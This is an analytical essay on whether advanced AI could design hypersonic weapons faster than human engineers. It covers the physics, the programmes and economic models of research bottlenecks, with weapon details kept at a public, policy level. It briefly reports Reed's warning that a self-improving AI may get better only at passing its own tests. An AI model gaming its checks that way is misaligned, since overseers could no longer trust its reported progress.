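# Could advanced AI design hypersonic weapons faster or better than human engineers?

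## What hypersonic weapons are and how they are developed

Hypersonic weapons are missiles that manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than about five times the speed of sound. The United States, China and Russia all have some in service. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2024), a background report for the US Congress, lists Australia, India, France, Germany and Japan among the other countries developing the technology. American work on hypersonic flight goes back to at least the 1950s, but the US Army did not complete its first battery of hypersonic missiles until 2026.

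That slow history bears on a wider dispute about how much AI could speed up weapons development. Some writers expect AI with far more cognitive capacity than human engineering teams to cut development from decades to years or less. Others argue that materials, airflow, testing and factories set the pace, so more thinking would help little. The answer depends largely on what causes the delays.

### Types of weapon

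A vehicle's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Hypersonic flight begins at about Mach 5. Sound travels more slowly in the colder air at high altitude, so Mach 5 is a lower speed there than at the ground. *Hypersonic Weapons* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the speed of sound as roughly 660 miles per hour at a representative altitude for these weapons. Mach 5 at that altitude is about 3,300 miles per hour.

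A boost-glide weapon has two main parts, a rocket and an unpowered glider. The rocket carries the glider to the edge of space and releases it. The glider then uses lift from the air to extend its range and steer towards its target.

A hypersonic cruise missile flies under power within the atmosphere, usually with a scramjet, a jet engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. Like other jet engines, a scramjet takes its oxygen from the air, which saves the weight of the oxidiser a rocket must carry. It has no spinning compressor and relies on the missile's speed to compress the incoming air, so a rocket must first accelerate the missile. The fuel has to mix with the air and burn in the time the air takes to cross the engine, around a thousandth of a second.

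Long-range ballistic missiles also fly at hypersonic speed, exceeding Mach 20 according to Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons*, an analysis by independent weapons physicists. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) distinguishes hypersonic weapons from ballistic missiles by their ability to change course. After its rocket burns out, a ballistic warhead coasts along an arc set by gravity, so a defender who tracks it can predict where it will land, but a glider can turn on the way. GAO therefore excludes intercontinental ballistic missiles from its count of hypersonic programmes.

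The distinction between hypersonic gliders and ballistic missiles is not sharp. Some ballistic warheads can steer late in their descent, and a ballistic missile on a flattened path can arrive as soon as a glider or sooner. Turning also reduces a glider's range. The physicists in Scientific American calculated that a glider at Mach 15 would need about seven minutes to turn 30 degrees and would lose about 450 kilometres of a 3,000-kilometre range.

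### Why flight at this speed is hard

Air ahead of a slow aircraft begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives, because pressure disturbances travel ahead of it at the speed of sound. A hypersonic vehicle outruns these disturbances, so the air piles up in a shock wave, a very thin layer across which pressure, density and temperature jump. Behind a strong shock, the air can reach thousands of degrees, and its oxygen molecules split into single atoms that attack the vehicle's surface. Engineers can no longer treat this air as a simple gas with fixed properties, because the chemical reactions and the temperature affect each other, and the surface material affects both.

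Heating is the hardest part, and it rises steeply with speed. Each second, one square metre of surface facing the flow meets a mass of air equal to the air's density ρ times the speed v, and each kilogram of that air carries a kinetic energy of ½v² relative to the vehicle. The energy arriving per second is therefore ½ρv³. Most of it stays in the air, but the share that reaches the nose also rises roughly with the cube of speed at a given altitude. Flying 20% faster therefore gives about 1.7 times the heating (1.2³ ≈ 1.73), and doubling the speed gives about eight times. Flying higher reduces heating because the air is thinner, but thinner air also provides less lift.

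Temperature rises more slowly than heating because a hot surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the surface sheds heat only by radiation, 1.7 times the heating makes it about 15% hotter, which is still a lot for a material near its limit. According to Scientific American, the leading edges of a glider can stay above 2,000 kelvins for sustained periods at Mach 10 and above, and 15% more would add 300 kelvins. A glider or cruise missile has to endure the heat for most of its journey and keep its shape well enough to steer, whereas a ballistic warhead meets dense air only near the end of its flight.

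Heating also rises sharply where the air next to the surface changes from smooth to turbulent flow, a change engineers call boundary-layer transition. This makes the heating difficult to predict, because small details of the surface and the surrounding air can shift where the transition happens.

### From concept to production

Development involves six kinds of work. Engineers start with a concept, deciding what the missile must do and choosing a broad shape, a means of propulsion and a flight path that might do it. In the calculations that follow, they use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of fluid motion numerically, to estimate airflow and heating. They use other programs to estimate stresses, how heat spreads through the structure and how the missile responds to its controls. Concept work and calculation are mostly thinking, and computers already do a good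 part of it.

Physical work begins with ground tests, in which technicians build a model or a part and put it in a wind tunnel or a heated chamber, or drive it along a rocket track. Flight tests of a complete missile follow, and each may take months to prepare and last only minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) cites Congress's budget analysts, who said in 2023 that extensive flight testing is needed to protect sensitive electronics, learn how various materials perform, and predict the aerodynamics at sustained temperatures as high as 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,650 degrees Celsius).

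Qualification is the testing that shows whether a part or material, as the factory makes it, reliably meets its requirements. One good specimen proves little, so engineers make many, then heat, load and break them. Production also depends on physical work. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) describes the factory that assembles a missile for both the US Navy and the US Army. Staff found a contaminated container of heat-protective coating, assembly kits were missing parts, and workers sometimes had to take half-built missiles apart. New workers need about a year before they can work independently.

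These kinds of work overlap, and a problem discovered late can set a programme back several steps. After problems in early flights of their shared missile, the two services paused production until it had flown successfully, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. The US government tracks technology readiness on a nine-level scale, where level 3 is a proof of concept and level 6 is a prototype. GAO has found that moving up one level can take multiple years and gets harder near the top. GAO judged the Air Force's main hypersonic cruise missile technologically immature, Army Times (2026) reported, although the fast-track procurement route it followed allows only two to five years to produce something usable.

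### Systems in service and in test by late 2026

The Army's boost-glide missile, Dark Eagle, is the most advanced American system. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who is responsible for buying it, described it as "fully fielded" in *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* (Forces News, 30 November 2026). The Army had planned to deploy the first battery in 2023, and it expects to complete the second in early 2027. The Navy calls its version of the same missile Conventional Prompt Strike and plans to test it from a destroyer in 2027. The Air Force has a separate boost-glide missile for its B-52 bombers, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon. It awarded a $694 million production contract for that missile on 29 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program with $694M contract*).

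American hypersonic cruise missiles are further behind. The Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, which GAO judged immature, had only just begun flight testing in October 2026, when *First Release Of USAF's New HACM Hypersonic Cruise Missile Has Happened* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported its first release, over an Australian range. The Navy is also testing a cheaper hypersonic missile, Blackbeard, and wants it in service by 2028, according to *Blackbeard Hypersonic Missile Seen Flying On F/A-18 Super Hornet* (Trevithick, 2026).

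The May 2026 primer from the Congressional Research Service is the best official public account of Chinese and Russian hypersonic weapons. China has deployed the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a glider, and has developed an air-launched version of the YJ-21, a hypersonic anti-ship ballistic missile. A US general seemed to confirm that China's intercontinental DF-41 could carry a glider. Russia announced in December 2019 that it had activated two long-range missiles carrying its nuclear-armed Avangard glider. It also has a hypersonic cruise missile, Zircon. *DARPA developing hypersonic cruise missile to evade enemy air defenses* (Peck, 2026) includes a photograph of a Zircon launch from a Russian frigate in October 2020.

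The dates are a poor measure of engineering skill because American gliders carry conventional warheads, which have to strike much closer to the target than nuclear ones. The Congressional Research Service considers American gliders harder to develop for that reason.

### What it would mean to go beyond human engineers

AI might outdo human engineers by delivering the same weapon sooner. Dark Eagle offers a baseline: the Army began the prototype effort in 2019 and completed its first battery about seven years later. Little of that time can have been spent finding a shape, because the Pentagon chose a conical glider derived from an experimental warhead of the 1970s. Scientific American reports that it did so because the older technology carried less risk. An AI that could invent new shapes quickly would therefore have saved this programme very little time.

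It may also mean a better weapon, though a design can improve on one measure and get worse on another. One common measure for gliders is the lift-to-drag ratio, the lift a vehicle generates divided by the air resistance it meets. American hypersonic weapons tested in the 2010s appear to have stayed below 3, while ratios of 6 or more are possible in theory. But the physicists in Scientific American calculated that raising the ratio from 2.6 to 6 would lower a glider's surface temperature by at most 15% at a given speed. Flying 20% faster would roughly cancel that reduction. Buyers also want other things. Peck reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked companies in August 2026 for ideas for a cruise missile that greatly improves range, speed or altitude and is cheap enough to build in large numbers.

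The boldest claim, that AI would find a design humans would not have found, is hard to establish because it requires judging what good engineers would have tried with the same time and computers. Novelty also matters less than it seems. In the late 1950s, aerodynamicists conceived the waverider, a wedge-shaped craft that gains lift by trapping part of its own shock wave beneath it, but the idea has proved difficult to turn into working vehicles. An experimental American glider of the early 2010s based on the concept reached a lift-to-drag ratio of only 2.6. A new shape from an AI would also have to withstand the extreme heat of hypersonic flight.

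### Reasoning and discovery bottlenecks

Whether more intelligence speeds up a project depends on what is delaying it. A reasoning bottleneck ends once someone works out what existing knowledge already implies, whereas a discovery bottleneck ends only when someone obtains new facts from the physical world. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the best conceivable engineers could solve the problem without a laboratory, given every measurement anyone has made and unlimited time to think. If they would still need an experiment, the bottleneck is discovery.

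The missile factory in GAO's account had a clear reasoning bottleneck. The assembly instructions read like engineering specifications, and workers fresh from high school or vocational school could not follow them. Writing clearer instructions takes skill and effort but no new knowledge of hypersonic flight. By contrast, if existing data and theory do not settle whether an untried coating will stay on a glider through minutes of very hot, reactive air, someone has to test the coating by heating it.

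Many delays involve both analysis and testing. After a failed flight, a skilled analyst may be able to find the cause in the recorded data, but if the fault occurred in a part of the missile that had no sensor, the team needs another test. As calculations become more reliable, engineers can use them to answer questions that once required a wind tunnel, and one well-chosen experiment can replace several careless ones. The number of tests in past programs is therefore not a fixed minimum for future ones.

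Some delays belong to neither class. The Navy's first shipboard test is waiting mainly for the ship. Its refit needed 230,000 hours of unplanned labour, partly because the shipyard had to install more cabling than the original design included. A stopgap federal budget delayed the order for the third Dark Eagle battery's launchers by six months. Better planning might have identified the extra cabling earlier, but electricians would still have had to install it.

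## Would more thinking speed up engineering? The arguments and a simple model

Even if an AI removed every reasoning bottleneck from a missile programme, the discovery bottlenecks and the physical work would remain. People disagree about how long those would then take. Most of their arguments are about science and technology in general, and some apply to hypersonic weapons better than others.

### The case for a large speed-up

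The most detailed case comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. It concludes that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI systems together can do as much research as all human researchers. At that pace, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

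Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By the paper's estimate, the amount of research AI systems could do grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort grows at AI's rate. In the paper's conservative scenario, where training runs can get no larger, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

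Progress rises less than proportionally with research effort, and the paper accounts for this with a standard model from growth economics. The growth rate of technology is αS^λA^(−β), where S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time, so a hundred times the effort gives only about thirty times the progress. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With these values, research effort must grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. A ten-million-fold increase would produce more than 300 years of progress.

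So far the model treats research as pure thought. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds physical labour and equipment, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, because wages make up about 70% of research spending. If the physical inputs do not grow, speeding up progress tenfold takes about 3.7 times as much thinking as in the pure-thought model, a small difference next to a ten-million-fold increase. Another footnote tries a less favourable model, in which researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can only run one after another. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and the paper says the case "no longer seems clear".

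The headline figure is also an average across all technology. Mathematics, software and computational biology could supply most of a century's progress while fields that need slow experiments advanced much less, and the paper predicts this kind of unevenness. The figure could therefore be right overall but of little use for predicting progress in missiles.

The paper argues that in fields that do depend on experiments, abundant thinking would make each experiment far more productive. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing a series of experiments and analysing the data. It could also reuse old measurements and replace some experiments with simulations, including in materials science.

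Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task). In an online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect such minds to need fewer experiments and to learn more from each. They argue that sometimes the answer is already in existing data, a quicker test is just as reliable, or several quick, unreliable tests together give a reliable answer. A fast thinker can also run several experiments at once and separate the results afterwards, design equipment that runs experiments faster, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

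Most of these methods have counterparts in missile work. Engineers can reexamine old wind-tunnel and flight records and use one flight to answer several questions. Building for every possibility has greater drawbacks in a missile. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which were programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. The extra software added no weight. An engineer who cannot predict where the flow over a glider will turn turbulent can insulate the whole surface for the worst case, but the insulation adds weight, which reduces speed or range.

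Their historical examples vary in strength. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in the final two years. Researchers can clearly find and remove bottlenecks. But the project still took 13 years, and the improvement came partly from new equipment that someone had to build. Space probes are a closer match to missiles because each launch is expensive. Their builders think a great deal before launch to avoid mistakes, but they also shake, heat and cool the spacecraft in test chambers.

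The third example is general relativity. Astronomers didn't test Einstein's theory during an eclipse until 1919, years after he published it, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Careful thinkers could have accepted the theory without waiting for the eclipse. The bottleneck was reasoning, since astronomers had already measured the orbit, so the example offers little guidance for cases where nobody has made the relevant measurement.

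### Proofs that need no laboratory

Mathematics gives the best evidence of what AI can do when thinking is the only limit. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, followed the next day, as OpenAI reported that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Earlier in the year, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

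AI can therefore do original reasoning on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Some of that ability should carry over to engineering. Airflow, heat and stress follow equations, and a system that can prove hard theorems may also find faster or more accurate ways to solve these equations. It may identify an error in an analysis or a simpler explanation for a strange test result.

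Engineering calculations cannot be checked as quickly or with as much certainty as mathematical proofs. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows from its starting assumptions. An engineering calculation also starts from assumptions, such as how strong a part is or how fast hot oxygen eats into its surface, but a computer cannot confirm those by checking the algebra. If the factory made the part slightly differently from what was assumed, the calculation will give the wrong answer even if every step is correct.

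Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes the same distinction between software and physical products. AI can write a program, run it, find the fault and try again thousands of times on a computer. Drugs and computer chips reach a testing stage that requires physical processes. Missiles do too, though their control software can go through many rounds of testing on a computer first.

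AI that excels at mathematics and code may also turn out to be less good at other work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that skill comes from practice, and that practice needs a reliable signal of success. Programmers have produced a vast record of the work itself, in the form of code, whereas the written record of most other tasks only describes the work. Learning more efficiently from data does not help if the data do not exist. Reed also warns that an AI improving itself against its own tests may get better only at passing them. Even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known set of programming tasks.

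The mathematical proofs fit Reed's argument, because a proof checker gives accurate feedback with almost no effort, but they don't show that Reed is right about engineering. Some of the examples, such as winning an election or negotiating with a militia, depend on what other people want, which no simulation can reliably determine. Engineers can simulate air and metal far better, though how much better depends on the part of the problem.

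### Why the physical world may set the pace

The standard sceptical argument, that intelligence alone is not enough, is older than modern AI. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used the title word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself. His examples were ageing, particle physics and nuclear fusion. He argued that the published research lacks the facts needed to work out how cells age, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real system, which runs at its own speed. Kelly still expected a superhuman AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and objected mainly to the idea that discoveries would follow within days.

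As an example of thinkism, Kelly's essay quoted a scenario in which an AI solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since complicated his argument by predicting the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and it could go far beyond them because there were many measurements of a consistent kind. Its predictions also do not tell researchers everything they need to know to make a drug.

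Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and the optimists'. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. Economists ask the same about labour or machinery. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

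Amodei lists five things that could limit those returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Amodei names hardware and materials science among the slow parts, and notes that many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are inherently hard to predict. A superintelligence could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
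- Laws, institutions and habits slow things down.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

All five apply to hypersonic missiles. For instance, better theory could narrow the range of possibilities for boundary-layer transition without letting engineers predict where it will happen on a given day.

Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time as AI invents new experimental methods and tools, and predicts that the most important discoveries in biology could come ten or more times as fast. He gives three reasons, which can also serve as a test for other fields. A small number of scientists make a large share of the big discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Successful projects have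 also often been small and poorly funded.

Hypersonic weapons do badly on this test, at least for basic ideas. The waverider and the shape of Dark Eagle's glider are both decades old, so a lack of basic ideas probably hasn't held engineers back. The programmes are also large and expensive. By this test, AI might help more with smaller problems, such as finding a clever measurement or explaining a failure, where a talented person can save a team months.

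Sean Lavelle, a US Navy aerospace engineering officer, applies the same reasoning to weapons in *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon* (2025), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Military technology develops in a cycle in which experience in battle leads to an idea, scientists establish the facts behind it, engineers design and test something, and factories make it. Lavelle argues that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step, and that if AI made it abundant, laboratories, test ranges, production lines and data from the field would become scarce instead. He names wind tunnels and high-temperature chambers among the facilities that only the physical world can supply.

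Lavelle concludes that the United States should build those facilities before the AI arrives. Lavelle does not estimate how long development would take without them, and accepts that the pace of military innovation could shift from decades to weeks. The argument also gives a reason not to treat the physical limit as permanent. A government that believed it could make good use of ten times as many tests would have a strong reason to pay for more test facilities, although building them would take time too.

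### Studying one technology at a time

These arguments share the weakness that a claim about technology as a whole can be true on average but false for almost any particular technology. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), the research group Epoch AI criticizes its own field on this point, saying that researchers have studied how capable AI might become but have rarely asked how hard it would be to build any specific technology with it. Economic growth is a poor measure of that difficulty, because an economy could grow enormously without producing a particular device.

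Epoch AI proposes a method for estimating how long it would take to develop a technology with AI, or what resources that would need. The researcher first picks a technology and defines it concretely, then states what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control. Epoch AI found only one public example, Damon Binder's study of how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand solar power.

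To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of, Epoch AI starts with something easier to describe, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts. If they could build the technology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, smarter AIs might still succeed, but the analysis would show which abilities the answer depends on. Epoch AI points out that this kind of analysis has worked before, though it admits that it hand-picked the successes it cites. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

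Tsiolkovsky's case also shows that such a calculation leaves out the time engineering takes. He correctly showed that the idea was possible, but engineers then needed four decades to make it work. Hypersonic missiles are already known to be possible, so the question is how long the later stages of development take.

The method suits hypersonic missiles well because several countries have already built them, so there is a record of what took the time. A fair first assumption is that the AI does all the thinking in a programme as well as the best engineers and a hundred times as fast, but has to use existing laboratories, factories and test ranges. Giving it robots or new facilities is a separate assumption with its own effects on the schedule.

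### A formula for the speed-up

Suppose that thinking takes up a share c of a project's calendar time, and that AI makes the thinking k times faster. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the other work still takes 1 − c and the thinking now takes c/k. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes. The whole trip then takes an hour and 12 minutes, which is 2.5 times faster, and no car could make it more than three times faster.

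The share c matters far more than the speed k once k is large:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A mathematical proof is near the bottom of the table. For a missile, c is harder to measure than it looks, because engineers often think while a workshop builds the next part, and thinking faster then saves no time. Only thinking that the rest of the project has to wait for counts towards c.

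An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works in a missile development programme. The programme has six cycles of design and testing. In each cycle, engineers spend nine months thinking, and then technicians spend nine months building and testing, so the programme takes 108 months, or nine years.

| Change (each row keeps those above it) | Cycles | Thinking per cycle | Building and testing per cycle | Total | Speed-up |
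|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 6 | 9 months | 9 months | 108 months | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 6 | 0.09 months | 9 months | 54.5 months | About 2 times |
| Half as many cycles | 3 | 0.09 months | 9 months | 27.3 months | About 4 times |
| Building and testing in half the time | 3 | 0.09 months | 4.5 months | 13.8 months | About 8 times |

Making the thinking 100 times faster saves almost four and a half years. Making it 1,000 times faster would save only about two more weeks. If better judgement let engineers working at ordinary human speed get their designs right in three cycles instead of six, the programme in this example would take 54 months. That is slightly less than six cycles would take with thinking 100 times faster, and the same as they would take if thinking were instant.

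Each change in the table also requires something different. To halve the number of cycles, the AI has to predict test results well enough to avoid failures or learn more from each test. Halving the time for building and testing takes some combination of better planning, more staff, more equipment and quicker permission to fly. AI can help with the planning, but the rest costs money and takes time. The number of cycles could also rise if the AI proposed an unfamiliar design. With eight cycles and thinking 100 times faster, the programme would run only about 1.5 times as fast as the original.

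The speed-up formula is deliberately crude, but its inputs are similar to those in more careful work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two roughly correspond to c and k. The third needs a more flexible model, because the formula does not predict how much extra thinking will reduce the number of cycles, and in the worked example that reduction had to be entered by hand.

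### When thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. Let T be the amount of thinking, E the amount of experimentation and Y the pace of progress, each equal to 1 today. If thinking and experiments have equal weights, then

Y = [½E^ρ + ½T^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ describes how easily thinking can replace experiments. If ρ is negative and experiments stay at today's level (E = 1), T^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking increases without limit. The model's output therefore cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however much thinking is added. This maximum is 2 when ρ = −1, and 2⁴, or 16, when ρ = −0.25.

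| Exponent ρ | 100 times more thinking | A million times more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.3 times | 4.0 times | 4 times |
| −0.25 | 5.3 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 0 | 10 times | 1,000 times | No ceiling |

The row for −1 gives the same answer as the earlier formula with thinking at half the time, because the CES function becomes Amdahl's law when the exponent is −1 and the weight on thinking is c. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law with a fixed number of cycles therefore assumes that thinking is a poor replacement for experiments. The exponent can also be more negative, and at the extreme, extra thinking adds nothing unless experiments increase with it.

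The bottom row makes the same assumption as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although the paper uses a weight of 0.7 on thinking. Its footnote on physical inputs uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the CES function with an exponent of zero. Under this function, the need for physical work slows progress but can never stop it from accelerating, because enough extra thinking always makes up for missing experiments. The paper's small penalty for physical limits follows largely from this assumption.

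The model also assumes equal weights, and changing them can matter just as much. Raising the weight on experiments to 0.8 lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.25 with an exponent of −1, and from 16 to about 2.4 with an exponent of −0.25. Lowering the weight to 0.2 raises those ceilings to 5 and 625. A programme that is waiting for test slots therefore has much less to gain from AI than one that is short of good engineers, even if the exponent is the same.

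The ceiling also holds only if the number of experiments stays fixed. Doubling that number doubles the ceiling, which is why Lavelle advises building more test facilities.

### Why one unmeasured number decides the argument

Two people who agree completely about how clever AI will become could still disagree enormously about how much it would speed up missile development. With a million times more thinking, an exponent of −1 gives twice the pace of progress, while an exponent of zero gives a thousand times the pace. The exponent reflects how far thinking can replace tests of real hardware, and nobody has measured it for hypersonic weapons. Further evidence of AI's intelligence would not settle the disagreement.

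The nearest estimate covers research across the US economy. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measured new ideas by patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research workers and research equipment at 0.7 to 0.8. That corresponds to an exponent between about −0.43 and −0.25, and with equal weights the ceiling would be between 5 and 16. On this evidence, equipment is a bottleneck, but it limits progress much less than in the simple formula. However, patents cover fields as different as software and drugs, and filing one does not require a product that has passed a flight test.

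Research on AI itself shows how much such estimates can depend on their assumptions. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how the balance between computing power and staff changed at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. They then counted experiments relative to the size of the companies' largest models, assuming that useful experiments must grow with the models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers or experiments does little without adding more of the other.

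Neither result is secure, because Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But the results differ because the definition of an experiment changed, and that matters for missiles. Every missile programme has some questions about a full-sized glider that can be answered by testing a small sample in a heated chamber. These experiments are fairly cheap, and good thinking can get a lot out of them. Other questions can be answered only by flying a complete missile. Those experiments are scarce, and thinking is a weak substitute for them.

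*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, gives several reasons to distrust pessimistic exponents when predicting AI research. Most estimates come from situations in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, so they are weak evidence about a millionfold change. They measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI could also supply smarter and faster ones. They also usually cover short periods, and over longer ones the exponent tends to move towards zero as people reorganise their work to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Forethought suggests that the exponent for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher.

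The first of these points applies to missiles unchanged, and it weakens both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. The others need some adjustment. Forethought argues that AI researchers can get more experiments from the same computers by improving their algorithms, but better algorithms don't create more hours in a wind tunnel. The note suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, but reorganising a missile programme might mean building a new kind of test chamber. Forethought expects smaller gains in ordinary manufacturing, such as a washing-machine factory, than in AI research.

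Forethought also argues that progress in AI needs only one of several possible routes to work. Missile designers have several routes too, since they can fall back on an older shape or a more familiar material. But once they have chosen a design, its skin, structure, engine and electronics all have to survive the same flight, and good solutions for three of them can't make up for a failure in the fourth.

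More theory is unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published in October, assumes that the tasks in AI research complement each other and leaves experimental bottlenecks to later work. For hypersonic weapons, a single exponent would in any case average over very different activities. When engineers compare rough shapes on a computer, thinking can replace most of the experiments. But if a customer requires a set number of successful tests before accepting a part, thinking cannot replace any of them, although it may persuade the customer to ask for fewer. The most useful evidence would come from checking whether programmes with better calculations reached a working missile after fewer flights.

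## Which parts of hypersonic flight can be calculated

A calculation can replace a test only if engineers have good reason to trust the answer. Calculations of hypersonic airflow fall short in three ways. Engineers may know the equations but lack a computer fast enough to solve them. The equations may contain quantities that someone has to measure, such as the speed of a chemical reaction. The answer may also depend on small details of the particular vehicle and the air it flies through. Better reasoning would help with all three problems, but with some much more than others.

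### Turbulence costs too much to compute exactly

Moving air follows the Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the first half of the 19th century and balance mass, momentum and energy in every small volume of air. To solve them, a computer places a grid of points around the vehicle and calculates how the air at each point changes over a series of short time steps. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, as large ones break up into smaller ones. A direct numerical simulation includes all of them, so its grid has to be fine enough to capture the smallest.

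How small those are depends on the Reynolds number:

Re = UL/ν

Here U is the speed of the air, L is the length of the surface and ν is the kinematic viscosity, which is the air's viscosity divided by its density. The Reynolds number is the ratio of the air's momentum to the friction inside it. When it is high, friction smooths out only very small eddies, so a simulation needs a great many grid points.

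Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, estimated how the computing needed for direct numerical simulation grows with the Reynolds number (Re). The number of grid points grows as Re^2.05 and the number of time steps as Re^0.86, so the total computing grows as Re^2.91. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number therefore needs about 800 times as much computing, which would take about 19 years to reach if computing power doubled every two years. The estimate is for low-speed flow along a flat plate, so it is only a guide for hypersonic vehicles, where shock waves and chemistry add to the computing needed.

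Engineers therefore use approximations. Large-eddy simulation calculates the bigger eddies and uses a formula for the effect of the smaller ones. Near a surface even the important eddies are tiny, so a cheaper version, called wall-modelled, also uses a formula for the air closest to the surface. The savings are large, as the exponents from Yang and Griffin show:

| Method | Extra computing for ten times the Reynolds number | Extra running time with unlimited processors |
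|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | About 800 times | About 7 times |
| Large-eddy simulation | About 500 times | About 7 times |
| Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation | About 14 times | About 1.4 times |

The right-hand column matters because processors can divide up the grid but must compute the time steps in order, as each step starts from the result of the one before. Wall-modelled simulation does best on both counts. Its drawback is that heating, which engineers most want to predict, happens at the surface, so the predicted value comes partly from the formula.

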